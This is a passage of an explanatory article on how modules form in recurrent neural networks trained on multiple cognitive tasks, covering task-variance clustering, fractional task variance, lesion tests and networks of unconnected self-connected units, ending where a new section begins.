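# Functional and anatomical modules in trained neural networks, and which of them can be reused for new tasks

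## Recurrent networks, shared subtasks and two meanings of "module"

A neural network is modular if its parts do different jobs, if connections are stronger within parts than between them, or both. Brains are modular in both senses. For example, visual object recognition depends on one pathway of the cortex, and starting a voluntary movement depends on a few motor and premotor regions. An artificial neural network consists of simple numerical units with adjustable connections. It often begins training with every unit connected to every other and no division into parts, but training can still produce groups of units with distinct jobs without anyone designing them.

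Much of the interest in such groups is about reuse. Tasks often share steps, such as holding a direction in memory, and these shared steps are called subtasks. If new tasks are combinations of old subtasks, a network that keeps a separate solution for each subtask should learn new tasks quickly, because it only has to combine solutions it already has. Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) start from this argument in *Growing Brains*. The argument doesn't specify what a solution consists of. It might be a group of units, the connections among them, or a pattern of activity that runs through the whole network and has no units of its own. In October 2026, Shi, Ouyang and Qian wrote in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* that how learning organises shared computation into reusable components "remains poorly understood".

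### The network

Most of the evidence comes from recurrent neural networks (RNNs), whose units feed back into one another, so that the state of the network carries over from one time step to the next. Liu and colleagues use a very simple kind, as do Khona, Chandra and colleagues (2022), in *Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints*. Two equations define it:

$$\mathbf{h}_{t+1} = \phi(\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{u}_t + \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}_t)$$

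$$\mathbf{o}_{t+1} = \mathbf{c} + \mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\mathbf{h}_{t+1}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_t$ lists the activity of every hidden unit at time $t$, $\mathbf{u}_t$ lists the inputs and $\mathbf{o}_t$ the outputs. In the top equation, the state update, each unit takes a weighted sum of the current inputs and all the units' activity one step earlier, adds a constant (its bias, an entry of $\mathbf{b}$), and passes the result through the activation function $\phi$, a fixed curve. Common choices are softplus, $\ln(1+e^x)$, which is never negative, and tanh, which runs from −1 to 1. In the bottom equation, the readout, each output is a plain weighted sum of the units' activity plus a bias, an entry of $\mathbf{c}$.

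The input weights $\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}$ determine which units each input excites or inhibits, and how strongly. The output weights $\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}$ determine how much each unit counts toward each output. Only the recurrent weights $\mathbf{W}$ let earlier activity affect the current state. If they were all zero, the network would retain no trace of a stimulus once it disappeared. They are also by far the most numerous. The main network of Liu and colleagues has 400 hidden units, 53 inputs and 17 outputs, so it has 160,000 recurrent weights, 21,200 input weights and 6,800 output weights.

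Because the output is a weighted sum of the network's activity, changes in activity that cancel out in the sum leave the output unchanged. A network can therefore store a direction without yet responding to it. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) observed this in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*. During a memory period, the network stored the remembered direction in activity that had no effect on the output, and the signal to respond then rotated it into activity that did.

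Driscoll and colleagues use a "leaky" version of the state update, in which a unit keeps part of its old activity:

$$\mathbf{h}_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{h}_t + \alpha\,\phi(\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{u}_t + \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}_t)$$

They also add noise, which this form leaves out. The number $\alpha$ is the length of a time step divided by the unit's time constant. With steps of 20 milliseconds and a time constant of 100 milliseconds, $\alpha$ is 0.2, and a unit keeps 80% of its activity from one step to the next. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the simple equation.

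In the standard set-up, training adjusts all three sets of weights and the biases to reduce the difference between the network's output and the correct output, and this error has no term for subtasks.

### A trial of the 20-task battery

The standard test for these networks is a set of 20 cognitive tasks that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2019. Later papers call it 20-Cog-tasks. Most of the tasks are simplified versions of experiments that neuroscientists run on animals, and all 20 use the same inputs and outputs.

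Two rings of input units carry the stimuli. Each ring represents one kind of stimulus, such as direction of motion or colour on a colour wheel, and each unit on a ring has a preferred direction. A stimulus at 90° most strongly excites the units that prefer 90° and excites their neighbours less, which makes a bump of activity on the ring. A fixation input stays at 1 while the network should withhold its response, and in most tasks its drop to 0 is the "go" signal. The rule input has one line per task, with the current task's line at 1 and the rest at 0 ("one-hot" coding). The outputs are a fixation unit, which should stay active until the response, and a ring on which a bump marks the response direction. The 2019 version has 32 units per ring, which gives 85 inputs and 33 outputs. Liu and colleagues use 16 per ring, which gives 53 inputs and 17 outputs.

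In a trial of the Delayed Go task, the rule line for that task stays on throughout. At first the fixation input is on and there is no stimulus, and the correct output is an active fixation unit and an inactive response ring. A stimulus then appears briefly, for example at 90°, followed by a delay of between 200 and 1,600 milliseconds in the original version. During the delay the inputs are exactly the same as they would be after a stimulus at 270°, so only the network's own state can distinguish the two cases. When the fixation input drops, a bump of activity should appear at 90° on the response ring. Yang and colleagues counted a response as correct if it fell within 36° of the target and the network had not broken fixation early.

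The rule input works in a simpler way than its name suggests. Multiplying $\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}$ by a one-hot vector just picks out one column of the matrix. So the state update for task $k$ is

$$\mathbf{h}_{t+1} = \phi(\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{r}_k + \mathbf{W}_{\text{stim}}\mathbf{s}_t + \mathbf{w}_{\text{fix}} f_t + \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}_t),$$

where $\mathbf{s}_t$ is the stimulus, $f_t$ the fixation signal and $\mathbf{r}_k$ the column that belongs to the task. Switching tasks means swapping one constant vector for another. The recurrent weights, the stimulus weights and the readout are the same for all 20 tasks.

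One-hot labels also carry no information about which tasks are alike, because any two labels are equally far apart. The label for Go is no closer to the label for Delayed Go than to any other task's label. Khona and colleagues kept this coding in their own, harder battery so that the rule input could not directly show which tasks share subtasks. If a trained network treats related tasks alike, it learned to do so in training, and the learned similarity may lie in the columns $\mathbf{r}_k$ as well as in the recurrent weights.

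### How tasks share subtasks

The 20 tasks fall into five families. Three tasks require a response toward a stimulus (the Go family) and three require a response away from it (the Anti family). Five require a choice between two simultaneous stimuli based on their strength, and five require the same choice with a delay between the stimuli. In the last four, the correct response depends on whether two successive stimuli match. Four of the six Go and Anti tasks are enough to show the shared structure.

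| Task | Stimulus at the go signal | Correct response | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | still on | toward the stimulus | respond |
| Delayed Go | gone | toward the stimulus | hold in memory, respond |
| Anti | still on | opposite the stimulus | reverse, respond |
| Delayed Anti | gone | opposite the stimulus | hold in memory, reverse, respond |

Delayed Go adds a memory step to Go, and Delayed Anti adds the same step to Anti. A network that has learned Go, Delayed Go and Anti has therefore been trained on every part of Delayed Anti, but never on all of them together. Driscoll and colleagues compare this to a person who can move their eyes toward a cue and has learned elsewhere to do the opposite of what a cue indicates. That person can quickly learn to look away from the cue. Combining learned subtasks in this way is usually called compositionality.

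(The names vary between papers, and confusingly so. *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* describes the same four tasks as DelayPro, MemoryPro, DelayAnti and MemoryAnti, and Driscoll and colleagues use these names too. Their "Delay" tasks are the ones in which the stimulus stays on, so DelayPro corresponds to Go, and MemoryPro to Delayed Go.)

A network need not follow the table's description of the tasks. Delayed Anti has at least two correct solutions. A network can hold the stimulus direction through the delay and reverse it at the end, or reverse it at once and hold the response direction. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on Delayed Go and Delayed Anti together and found that the networks reversed the direction early. Activity in the two tasks separated while the stimulus was on, and both tasks then used the same memory mechanism to hold the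 direction of the coming response. An observer who looked only at the task descriptions could easily have guessed that this shared memory subtask stored the stimulus direction instead.

### Clusters and recombination are separate properties

Yang and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that clustering and compositionality are independent, so a network can have either without the other. A network is clustered if its units fall into groups that are each active in their own set of tasks. A unit's activity in a task is usually measured by its task variance, which is how much its activity varies across the stimuli of that task. A network is compositional if its solution to one task is made of parts that it also uses in others.

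Suppose that a network has a separate group of units for each of the 20 tasks. The network is clearly clustered, but Delayed Anti can't reuse any of the Delayed Go group, and a twenty-first task would need a new group. If the groups belong to subtasks instead, with one for memory and one for reversal, the network is both clustered and compositional. A large network with random connections can perform several tasks without any groups or reusable parts, because it mixes stimuli and rules in so many ways that a readout can pick out the right response for each task.

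The remaining combination, compositional without clusters, is the least obvious. Let one unit carry a memory signal $m$ and another a reversal signal $r$, and replace them with two units that carry mixtures:

$$y_1 = \frac{m+r}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{m-r}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both units now respond to both signals, so sorting units by what they respond to finds no groups. Both signals can still be recovered exactly; for example, $(y_1+y_2)/\sqrt{2}$ is $m$. The memory signal still has its own direction in the space of population activity, but that direction no longer lines up with a single unit. A set of such directions spans a subspace.

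Recordings from monkeys show a fairly similar pattern. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained two monkeys on three tasks. In the first, the animals judged the shape of an image and answered with an eye movement along one diagonal. In the second, they judged its colour and answered along the other diagonal. The third combined the colour judgement of the second task with the response diagonal of the first. In the lateral prefrontal cortex, a classifier trained to read the colour category from neural activity in one colour task could also read it in the other, although the eye movements differed. A classifier for the response also worked across the two tasks that shared a diagonal. Yet individual neurons responded to mixtures of task variables. For colour, the sharing was weaker in three other cortical areas, and the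 striatum, a structure below the cortex, showed no significant sign of it. Decoding also shows only that two tasks hold information in the same format, and doesn't show that the behaviour depends on it.

Artificial networks allow the causal test. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained RNNs on 11 of the 20 tasks and looked for a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs task A and spares task B while another does the reverse. They compared Anti with a task of choosing the stronger of two stimuli. In tanh networks, silencing the units that favoured one task or the other gave a dissociation score of 0.00, while silencing subspaces found by rotating the activity gave 0.37. Softplus networks scored 0.59 with units and 0.73 with rotated subspaces, so the tanh networks do separate the two tasks, but only about half as well.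 The two tasks share no subtask, however. The result shows that computations can be separable without specialised units, but not whether those networks could recombine them.

### Functional and anatomical modules

The groups discussed so far are functional modules, meaning groups of units with similar activity profiles across tasks, whatever the connections between them. An older use of "module" concerns wiring. Structural modularity is the degree to which connections are denser or stronger within groups of units than between them. *Functional Modularity in Mind and Machine* makes a similar distinction between architectural modules, which are formed by explicit connections, and functional modules, which are detectable only in how a subset of units behaves.

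Because the definitions differ, measuring both properties in the same network can give different answers. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, measured both in RNNs that they pushed toward specialisation during training. Groups appeared in the correlations between units' activity earlier than in the weights, and they ended up clear in the activity but only moderate in the weights. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found in small artificial networks that structural modularity does not in general guarantee functional specialisation.

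Liu and colleagues combine the two ideas and add spatial position. They define an anatomical module as a functional module whose units are also strongly coupled to one another and close together in space. Units in an ordinary RNN have no position, so Liu and colleagues assigned each one a place on a grid and penalised long connections during training.

They claim that functional modules alone can be short-lived, because the groups may mostly reflect correlations in the inputs and could disappear when those correlations change, whereas anatomical modules form "a robust substrate for solving the same subtasks in the future". The question is whether strong coupling and closeness in space determine which modules a network can reuse.

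## Functional modules: units grouped by what they are active for

Researchers usually find functional modules by measuring how much each unit responds in each task, then grouping units whose responses are similar across tasks. The method comes from *Clustering and compositionality of task representations in a neural network trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of their 2019 paper on the 20-task battery. Their main networks have 256 softplus units and train on all 20 tasks in random order. Networks of 128 to 512 units gave similar results.

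### From activity to clusters

Yang and colleagues start with task variance. They run the trained network on many stimuli of one task and record every unit. At each moment they compute the variance of a unit's activity across trials, and they then average that variance over time:

$$\text{TV}_i(A) = \Big\langle \big[\, r_i(j,t) - \langle r_i(j',t) \rangle_{j'} \,\big]^2 \Big\rangle_{j,t}$$

Here $r_i(j,t)$ is the activity of unit $i$ in trial $j$ of task $A$ at time $t$, and angle brackets mean an average over the subscripts. The average leaves out the period before the stimulus. The 2019 version also switched off the network's internal noise for this analysis.

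With four stimuli, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, a unit that prefers 90° might have activities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 at a single moment. The mean is 0.5 and the squared deviations are 0, 0.16, 0 and 0.16, so the variance is 0.08. A unit that prefers 270° might have activities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which also have a variance of 0.08. A unit that stays at 0.9 for every stimulus has a variance of 0.

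Units with opposite preferred directions can end up in the same group, even though their input and output weights differ. The analysis drops units that respond only to the rule or to the passage of time, because their task variance is zero. A unit that only switched other units on for one task would belong to no functional module, even if the task depended on it.

Task variance also depends on which stimuli the test includes, so a functional grouping based on it can change with the inputs. For example, if a unit responds only to directions near 90° and every test stimulus lies near 270°, its task variance falls to about zero, even though its weights have not changed.

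Each unit now has 20 task variances. Yang and colleagues discard units whose variances add up to 0.001 or less, then divide each remaining unit's variances by its largest one. A unit with variances of 0.02 in Anti, 0.01 in Delayed Anti and 0 in every other task gets the profile 1, 0.5, 0. A unit with variances ten times as large (0.2, 0.1 and 0) gets the same profile. This keeps the most active units from dominating the grouping, but it also means that strong and weak units are treated alike.

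A profile is a point in a space with 20 dimensions, one per task. The k-means algorithm sorts these points into $k$ clusters. It places $k$ starting centres, assigns each unit to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its units, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. *MultiTask Network*, the code that Yang and colleagues released, runs k-means from 20 different sets of starting centres.

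Someone still has to choose $k$. Yang and colleagues use the silhouette score, which for one unit is

$$s_i = 1 - \frac{d_{i,\text{intra}}}{d_{i,\text{inter}}}$$

where $d_{i,\text{intra}}$ is the unit's average distance to the other units in its cluster and $d_{i,\text{inter}}$ is its average distance to the units in the nearest other cluster. (This form assumes that the distance within the cluster is the smaller one.) With distances of 0.4 and 1.0, the score is 0.6. A score near 0 means that the unit would fit about as well next door. The researchers average the score over all units, try every $k$ from 2 to 30, and keep the $k$ with the highest average.

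This procedure always returns at least two clusters, because the score needs a second cluster for comparison. K-means also assigns every unit to a cluster, even if the unit's profile lies halfway between two groups. Only the score, therefore, is evidence that clusters exist. The score axis in the released plotting code ends at 0.32, so the scores were probably no higher than that. At 0.3, a typical unit is 70% as far from members of its own cluster as from members of the nearest other one, which falls short of tight, well-separated groups.

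### Ten, twelve or fifteen clusters

Yang and colleagues (2019) write that their example network has about 15 clusters, but they number only 12 in their main figure. In the 2017 preprint, they reported about 10.

The preprint's count is probably lower because the rule for choosing $k$ changed. In 2017 Yang and colleagues chose the first $k$ after which the score fell, but in 2019 they chose the $k$ with the highest score overall. If the score rises up to 10 clusters, dips at 11 and peaks at 15, the old rule gives 10 and the new one gives 15. The released code still contains both rules, with the old one disabled.

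The gap between 12 and 15 is harder to explain, and Yang and colleagues don't comment on it. Chance in the clustering probably didn't cause it. K-means starts from random positions, but the code fixes the random seed, so repeating the analysis on the same network should give the same answer. The two counts probably come from different networks or from different stages of the analysis, so "about 15" is best read as a rough figure.

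What the clusters are active for matters more than how many there are, and Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in independently trained networks. One cluster is active mainly in the Anti family. Two others are active in decision tasks, one for stimuli on the first input ring and one for stimuli on the second. Another is active in decisions between stimuli, whether they are simultaneous or separated by a delay. One task can draw on several clusters, and units tend to group by a process that several tasks share. Yang and colleagues concluded that training had produced units dedicated to such processes rather than to single tasks.

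Task variance is only coarse evidence for that conclusion, because it averages over the whole trial. A unit that varies in Delayed Go could be encoding the stimulus, storing it or producing the response. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for each period of each task, and found a cluster that was active during the response but not during the stimulus. Their choice of $k$ was less principled in this analysis. According to a comment in *MultiTask Network*, the silhouette rule didn't work well for task periods, and the code sets the number of clusters to 10.

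Driscoll and colleagues analyzed 15 tasks period by period. Without noise, a network's inputs stay constant within a task period, so each period is a separate computation. They calculated each unit's variance in every period and grouped the units with hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree of ever larger groups and then cuts it at a chosen distance. They chose the cut that best separated distances between clusters from distances within them. In networks whose units could only have positive activity, they too found clusters, and lesioning a single cluster impaired some computations but not others.

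The original method also works outside the 20-task battery. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* applies it to networks that perform five tasks and have separate excitatory and inhibitory units. In a representative network, the best number of clusters was three for the excitatory units and two for the inhibitory units. The search allowed no fewer than two clusters, so the inhibitory count alone is weak evidence of clustering. Some units were active in all five tasks and others in only one or two.

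### Which networks form clusters

Whether clusters form depends heavily on the activation function, which has nothing to do with the tasks. In the 2019 paper, Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks, one for every combination of five settings:

- four activation functions
- two architectures
- two ways of setting the initial recurrent weights
- four strengths of a penalty on large weights
- four strengths of a penalty on high activity

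The activation functions were softplus, ReLU (which replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged), tanh, and "ReTanh", which is tanh with negative values replaced by zero. Softplus and ReLU grow without limit, while tanh and ReTanh level off at 1. The architectures were the leaky RNN and a leaky version of the gated recurrent unit (GRU), in which learned gates control how quickly each unit changes and how much it affects the others.

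Among networks that learned all 20 tasks, the number of clusters ran from 2 to 30, the full range of the search. The activation function made much more difference to this number than the other four settings did. More than 80% of the softplus and ReLU networks had more than five clusters, while about 80% of the tanh and ReTanh networks had two.

No leaky RNN with tanh or ReTanh learned all 20 tasks, so all the networks with these saturating activation functions that succeeded were GRUs. This difference in architecture probably didn't distort the comparison between activation functions, because architecture had little effect on the number of clusters in softplus and ReLU networks, which learned the tasks both as leaky RNNs and as GRUs.

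It is less clear why the activation function matters. Yang and colleagues associate clusters with functions that don't saturate, but say the reason is still unknown. Driscoll and colleagues associate them with functions that are never negative. Softplus and ReLU fit both descriptions. ReTanh fits only the second, because it saturates. In the 2019 sweep its results were mostly like those of tanh, which suggests that ruling out negative activity is not enough to produce clusters. This evidence is thin, because the 80% figure pools tanh with ReTanh and the two groups measured clusters differently.

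A network whose units form two clusters can still have separable parts, as Saha and colleagues showed with rotated subspaces in tanh networks.

### Comparing two tasks unit by unit

Clustering assigns each unit to one group on the basis of all 20 tasks. To compare just two tasks, Yang and colleagues use the fractional task variance (FTV):

$$\text{FTV}_i(A,B) = \frac{\text{TV}_i(A) - \text{TV}_i(B)}{\text{TV}_i(A) + \text{TV}_i(B)}$$

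A unit's FTV runs from −1, if the unit varies only in task $B$, to +1, if it varies only in task $A$. It is 0 if the two variances are equal. A unit with task variances of 0.9 in $A$ and 0.1 in $B$ has an FTV of (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. Variances of 0.09 and 0.01 also give 0.8, because FTV depends only on the ratio of the two variances.

Each pair of tasks has a distribution of FTVs, calculated over every unit that is active in at least one of the two tasks. The 20 tasks make 190 pairs, and Yang and colleagues informally sorted their distributions by shape into five types. Their examples mostly come from the decision tasks. In DM 1, two stimuli appear together on ring 1 and the network should respond toward the stronger one. In Delayed DM 1, the two stimuli are separated in time. In Context DM 1 and Context DM 2, both stimuli appear on both rings, and the network should ignore ring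 2 in the first task and ring 1 in the second. The last pair in the table is DMC and DNMC, two matching tasks. DMC requires a response only if two successive stimuli belong to the same category, and DNMC only if they belong to different categories.

| Type | Distribution of FTV | Example | Use of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | peaks near −1 and +1, little between | DM 1 and Anti | almost no units in common |
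| Inclusive | strongly skewed to one side | Delayed DM 1 and DM 1 | no unit serves DM 1 without also serving Delayed DM 1 |
| Mixed | one broad peak around 0 | DM 1 and Context DM 1 | overlapping units, used to varying degrees |
| Disjoint-equal | peaks near −1, 0 and +1 | Context DM 1 and Context DM 2 | one private group each and one shared equally |
| Disjoint-mixed | many units at the ends, the rest spread out | DMC and DNMC | private units and a varied shared population |

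The shapes were stable. For each type, the distribution from one network closely matched the average over 20 networks.

Yang and colleagues also checked that these shapes depend on the roles of single units. They multiplied the network's activity by a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates the activity pattern without changing any distances within it. Each new "unit" is then a mixture of the old ones, as in the memory and reversal example earlier. The FTV distributions changed clearly. Because a rotation preserves any computation that a subspace carries, the original shapes must reflect how the network divides work among individual units.

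In tanh GRUs, the same pairs of tasks typically gave a single narrow peak, meaning that most units took part in both tasks about equally. Training networks on tasks one after another, with protection against forgetting, also made the distribution for Context DM 1 and Context DM 2 much more blended.

### Testing the groups with lesions

Task variance is a correlational measure, so a unit's activity can vary with the stimulus in a task without affecting the response. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare methods from neuroscience and AI interpretability, point out that finding the parts that are active during a function doesn't prove that they cause it. Researchers can lesion those parts to test whether the function depends on them.

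Yang and colleagues lesioned a unit by setting all its outgoing weights to zero, so it still received input but could no longer affect other recurrent units or the outputs. They lesioned each cluster in turn and measured the change in performance on all 20 tasks. In the released code, each measurement uses 256 test trials per task.

In the 2017 preprint, Yang and colleagues defined Anti units as units whose total task variance was greater over the three Anti tasks than over the other 17. Silencing all of them made the network fail completely at the Anti tasks and had essentially no effect on the rest. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect, so the damage depended on which units the researchers silenced and not just on how many.

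This is still a single dissociation, in which one lesion impairs some tasks and spares others. The impaired tasks might just be more fragile. He and colleagues therefore rate a double dissociation, in which each of two lesions impairs the task that the other spares, as stronger evidence. Neither task can then be the more fragile one in general, so the two must depend on at least partly different units.

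A double dissociation shows that the units are necessary for the task, but not that they are sufficient. To test sufficiency, a researcher can transplant the units' activity from one trial into another and check whether the behaviour follows. A successful transplant doesn't show that the units are necessary, since the network might also be able to produce the behaviour by other means. He et al. note that networks can compensate for interference with their parts, so good performance on a task after a lesion doesn't prove that the silenced units normally play no role in it.

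### The circuit for context-dependent decisions

Yang and colleagues gave the most complete account of how functional groups work together in 2019, when they analyzed how one example network performs two tasks, Context DM 1 and Context DM 2. The stimuli can be identical in both tasks, so the rule input alone has to determine which ring affects the choice.

Networks don't learn this solution easily. Yang and colleagues trained their networks on these two tasks five times as often as on the others, because with less training the networks got stuck combining the evidence from both rings regardless of the rule. This shortcut gives the right answer in almost 75% of trials.

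In the trained network, most units fell into three groups according to the share of their variance that belonged to Context DM 1:

$$f = \frac{\text{TV}(\text{Context DM 1})}{\text{TV}(\text{Context DM 1}) + \text{TV}(\text{Context DM 2})}$$

Group 1 has a share above 0.9, group 2 has a share below 0.1, and group 12 ("one-two") has a share between 0.4 and 0.6. Yang and colleagues use the name FTV for this share too, but these cut-offs fit the 0-to-1 axis of their figure, not the scale from −1 to +1. On that scale, FTV equals $2f - 1$, so the three groups have an FTV above 0.8, below −0.8, and between −0.2 and 0.2.

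The connections explain the division of labour:

- **From the stimulus:** ring 1 has strong, direction-specific connections to group 1 but not to group 2. Group 12 receives direction-specific input from both rings.
- **From the rule:** the line for Context DM 2 strongly inhibits group 1, and the line for Context DM 1 strongly inhibits group 2.
- **Between groups:** groups 1 and 2 each excite themselves, inhibit each other and excite group 12.
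- **To the response:** all three groups connect to the outputs.

In a Context DM 1 trial, the rule input keeps group 2's activity low. The stimuli on ring 1 drive group 1, which reinforces its own activity and suppresses group 2 further. Group 12 receives the evidence from ring 1 both directly and through group 1, but the evidence from ring 2 only directly. The extra route presumably lets the evidence from ring 1 determine the choice. In a Context DM 2 trial, the two groups swap roles.

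Lesion results support this picture. Removing group 1 left the network unable to perform Context DM 1 but kept its other tasks intact, and removing group 2 made it fail at Context DM 2. This is a double dissociation between two tasks that can have exactly the same stimuli. Removing group 12 impaired all the decision tasks. The network could still perform plain DM 1 without group 1, probably because ring 2 is inactive in that task, so there is nothing to filter out and the direct route to group 12 is enough.

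### Functional groups with patterned connections

Groups 1 and 2 came from a comparison of activity alone, but their connections also have a clear pattern. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found in the 2017 preprint that the Anti units excite one another and strongly inhibit the rest of the network. At least some functional groups in ordinarily trained networks therefore have distinctive connections among themselves, which qualifies Liu and colleagues' later description of such networks as having functional modules without anatomical ones.

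However, they are not fully anatomical modules, because the units have no positions in space. The strength of the coupling is also uncertain.

Yang and colleagues averaged only the connections between units that prefer similar stimulus directions, within 30° of each other for groups 1 and 2. Averaging over all pairs would have mixed units with very different preferences. The averages therefore describe how similarly tuned units interact, but don't measure how strongly the units in each group are connected overall.

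Connections from a unit to itself, called autapses, may also inflate the figure for self-excitation. Before training, the recurrent weights are a scaled identity matrix, so every unit has an autapse of about 0.5 and no connection to any other unit. For the Anti units, *MultiTask Network* leaves autapses out of the averages, with a comment that they tend to be positive, so the excitation there is between different units. Yang and colleagues mention no such exclusion for groups 1 and 2, so some of the self-excitation in those groups could be left over from the starting weights.

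The strong inhibition between groups 1 and 2 makes their structural modularity hard to judge. The colour scale for their average weights runs from −0.40 to 0.25, which suggests that the strongest inhibition is stronger than the strongest excitation. A measure that takes the sign of each weight into account would easily separate the two groups, but one that uses only the size of each weight might not separate them at all.

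The lesions can't show how much the coupling matters. In the Anti task, the stimulus is still on when the network responds. Yang and colleagues found that each Anti unit's preferred input and output directions are 180° apart. A unit that receives input from a stimulus at 90° and sends output to a response at 270° reverses the direction by itself, and the Anti rule inputs excite these units, so they are active in the right tasks. In principle, a set of such units could produce the reversed response without any connections among them. Silencing them would still abolish the response, because the lesion removes their output weights along with their recurrent ones.

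A sharper test would cut the connections within a group and leave its output weights in place. A more extreme test is to train a network with no connections between its units, and very similar clusters can appear there too.

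## Clusters that come from the inputs: the case of unconnected units

Khona and colleagues trained a network in which every recurrent connection is an autapse, a connection from a unit to itself. All the units receive the same inputs and contribute to the same outputs, but no unit can affect another. They released the work in 2022 and published it in *Neural Computation* in 2023.

In such a pool, the recurrent matrix $\mathbf{W}$ is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, so the state update splits into a separate equation for each unit. For unit $i$ in task $k$,

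$$h_i(t+1) = \phi\big(w_i h_i(t) + b_i + r_{ik} + x_i(t)\big)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of the unit's autapse, $r_{ik}$ is its rule-input weight for the task, and $x_i(t)$ is what it receives from the stimulus and fixation inputs. With 400 units, that leaves 400 recurrent weights instead of 160,000.

The pool of unconnected units learned the 20-task battery faster than a fully connected network. Khona and colleagues grouped its units by task variance, using hierarchical clustering and the silhouette score, and found 12 clusters. Yang and colleagues also numbered 12 clusters, but the match doesn't mean much because the two teams used different clustering methods.

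In a fully connected network, two units might have similar task-variance profiles because they receive similar inputs or because they drive each other. The units in the pool are not connected to each other, so only the inputs can cause the similarity. A unit's activity depends on its autapse, its bias, its input weights and the inputs themselves, so two units that share all of these behave identically in every task. Clusters in the pool must therefore come from patterns in the units' own weights.

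### What a single autapse can compute

It may seem odd that unconnected units can perform working-memory tasks at all. Khona and colleagues explain it with a linear autapse, which has no activation function:

$$h_{t+1} = W h_t + b$$

Here $W$ is the weight of the autapse and $b$ is everything else the unit receives, including its bias. If $b$ stays constant, applying the equation $t$ times gives

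$$h_t = h^* + W^t (h_0 - h^*), \qquad h^* = \frac{b}{1-W}$$

For a weight $W$ between 0 and 1, the activity approaches the fixed point $h^*$, and its distance from $h^*$ is multiplied by $W$ at each step. After $t$ steps the distance has been multiplied by $W^t = e^{-t/\tau}$, where the timescale is $\tau = -1/\ln W$.

| Weight $W$ | Fixed point | Timescale in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1$b$ | 0.4 |
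| 0.5 | 2$b$ | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 10$b$ | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 100$b$ | 99.5 |
| 1 | none, unless $b = 0$ | infinite |

A unit with a weight near 0 settles almost at once and then simply follows its current input. That is enough for Go, where the stimulus is still on when the network responds. With a weight of exactly 1, the unit adds up everything it has received:

$$h_T = h_0 + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} b_t$$

If the input then drops to zero, the sum stays constant indefinitely, because every value of the unit's activity is a fixed point.

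In a real delay, the rule and fixation inputs stay on, so a unit with a weight of 1 drifts by a constant amount at each step unless the bias cancels them. The drift is the same whether the stimulus was at 90° or 270°, so the difference between the two memories survives. A unit with a weight slightly below 1 can still keep much of its stored value. With steps of 20 milliseconds, the longest delay in the original battery lasts 80 steps, after which a unit with a weight of 0.99 retains 45% of its value. If all the memory units leak at the same rate, the stored pattern gets weaker but still points in the same direction.

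Several units with a weight of 1 can also add a sequence of input vectors, because each unit sums its own inputs. This makes it possible to compare stimuli that never appear together. Suppose that each of 16 such units receives input from one unit of a stimulus ring. A stimulus at 0° with strength 1.1 appears and disappears, and then one at 180° with strength 0.9 appears for the same length of time. The pool now holds both bumps, and the one at 0° is taller. If the network responds in the direction of its most active output unit, it chooses the stronger stimulus, even though no unit compares the two.

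Khona and colleagues found two classes of autapse in the trained pool, which correspond to these two regimes.

Under these equations, silencing a unit in the pool can't disturb the other units, so the network loses only that unit's contribution to the output. The damage can still be selective. If a lesion removes every unit with a weight near 1, the remaining units retain the stimulus for only a step or two. Performance on Delayed Go must then fall to chance, while performance on Go need not suffer. Selective lesion effects are therefore not evidence that units are coupled, as the Anti units already suggested.

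### How rule inputs sort units into groups

In the pool, the task can influence a unit only through the rule-input weight $r_{ik}$. Khona and colleagues found a block structure in the correlations among these weights after training, meaning that the weights fell into groups whose members resembled one another. The one-hot labels contain no such groups, so they must have come from training.

An example with invented numbers shows how rule weights can produce clusters. A unit computes $\text{ReLU}(s + r)$, where the stimulus $s$ is either −1 or +1 and $r$ is the unit's rule weight for the current task. With $r = +1$, the unit's activity is 0 for one stimulus and 2 for the other, so its mean and variance are both 1. With $r = -2$, the sum is −3 or −1. The ReLU turns both into 0, so the rule weight has switched the unit off and its variance is 0.

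Suppose we have four of these units. Units 1 and 2 have a rule weight of +1 in task A and −2 in task B, and units 3 and 4 have −2 in task A and +1 in task B. We then add a task C with a new rule vector and leave every other weight unchanged.

| Unit | Rule weights in A, B, C | Task variances in A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1, −2, +1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | +1, −2, −2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | −2, +1, +1 | 0, 1, 1 |
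| 4 | −2, +1, −2 | 0, 1, 0 |

In tasks A and B, the units form two perfect clusters, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Members of a cluster have identical profiles, so the silhouette score is 1. No connection holds either cluster together. In task C, the active units are 1 and 3, one from each cluster. If the analysis includes all three tasks and keeps the original clusters, the score falls to 0.36. (Each unit is now at distance 1 from its partner and at an average distance of 1.57 from the other two.)

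Liu and colleagues mean this kind of dependence when they call functional modules short-lived. But the example shows only that a grouping can dissolve, not whether groups that depend on inputs are less useful for new tasks. Training sets the rule vector for a new task, and that vector could just as well switch units 1 and 2 on together.

### Why the rectifier matters

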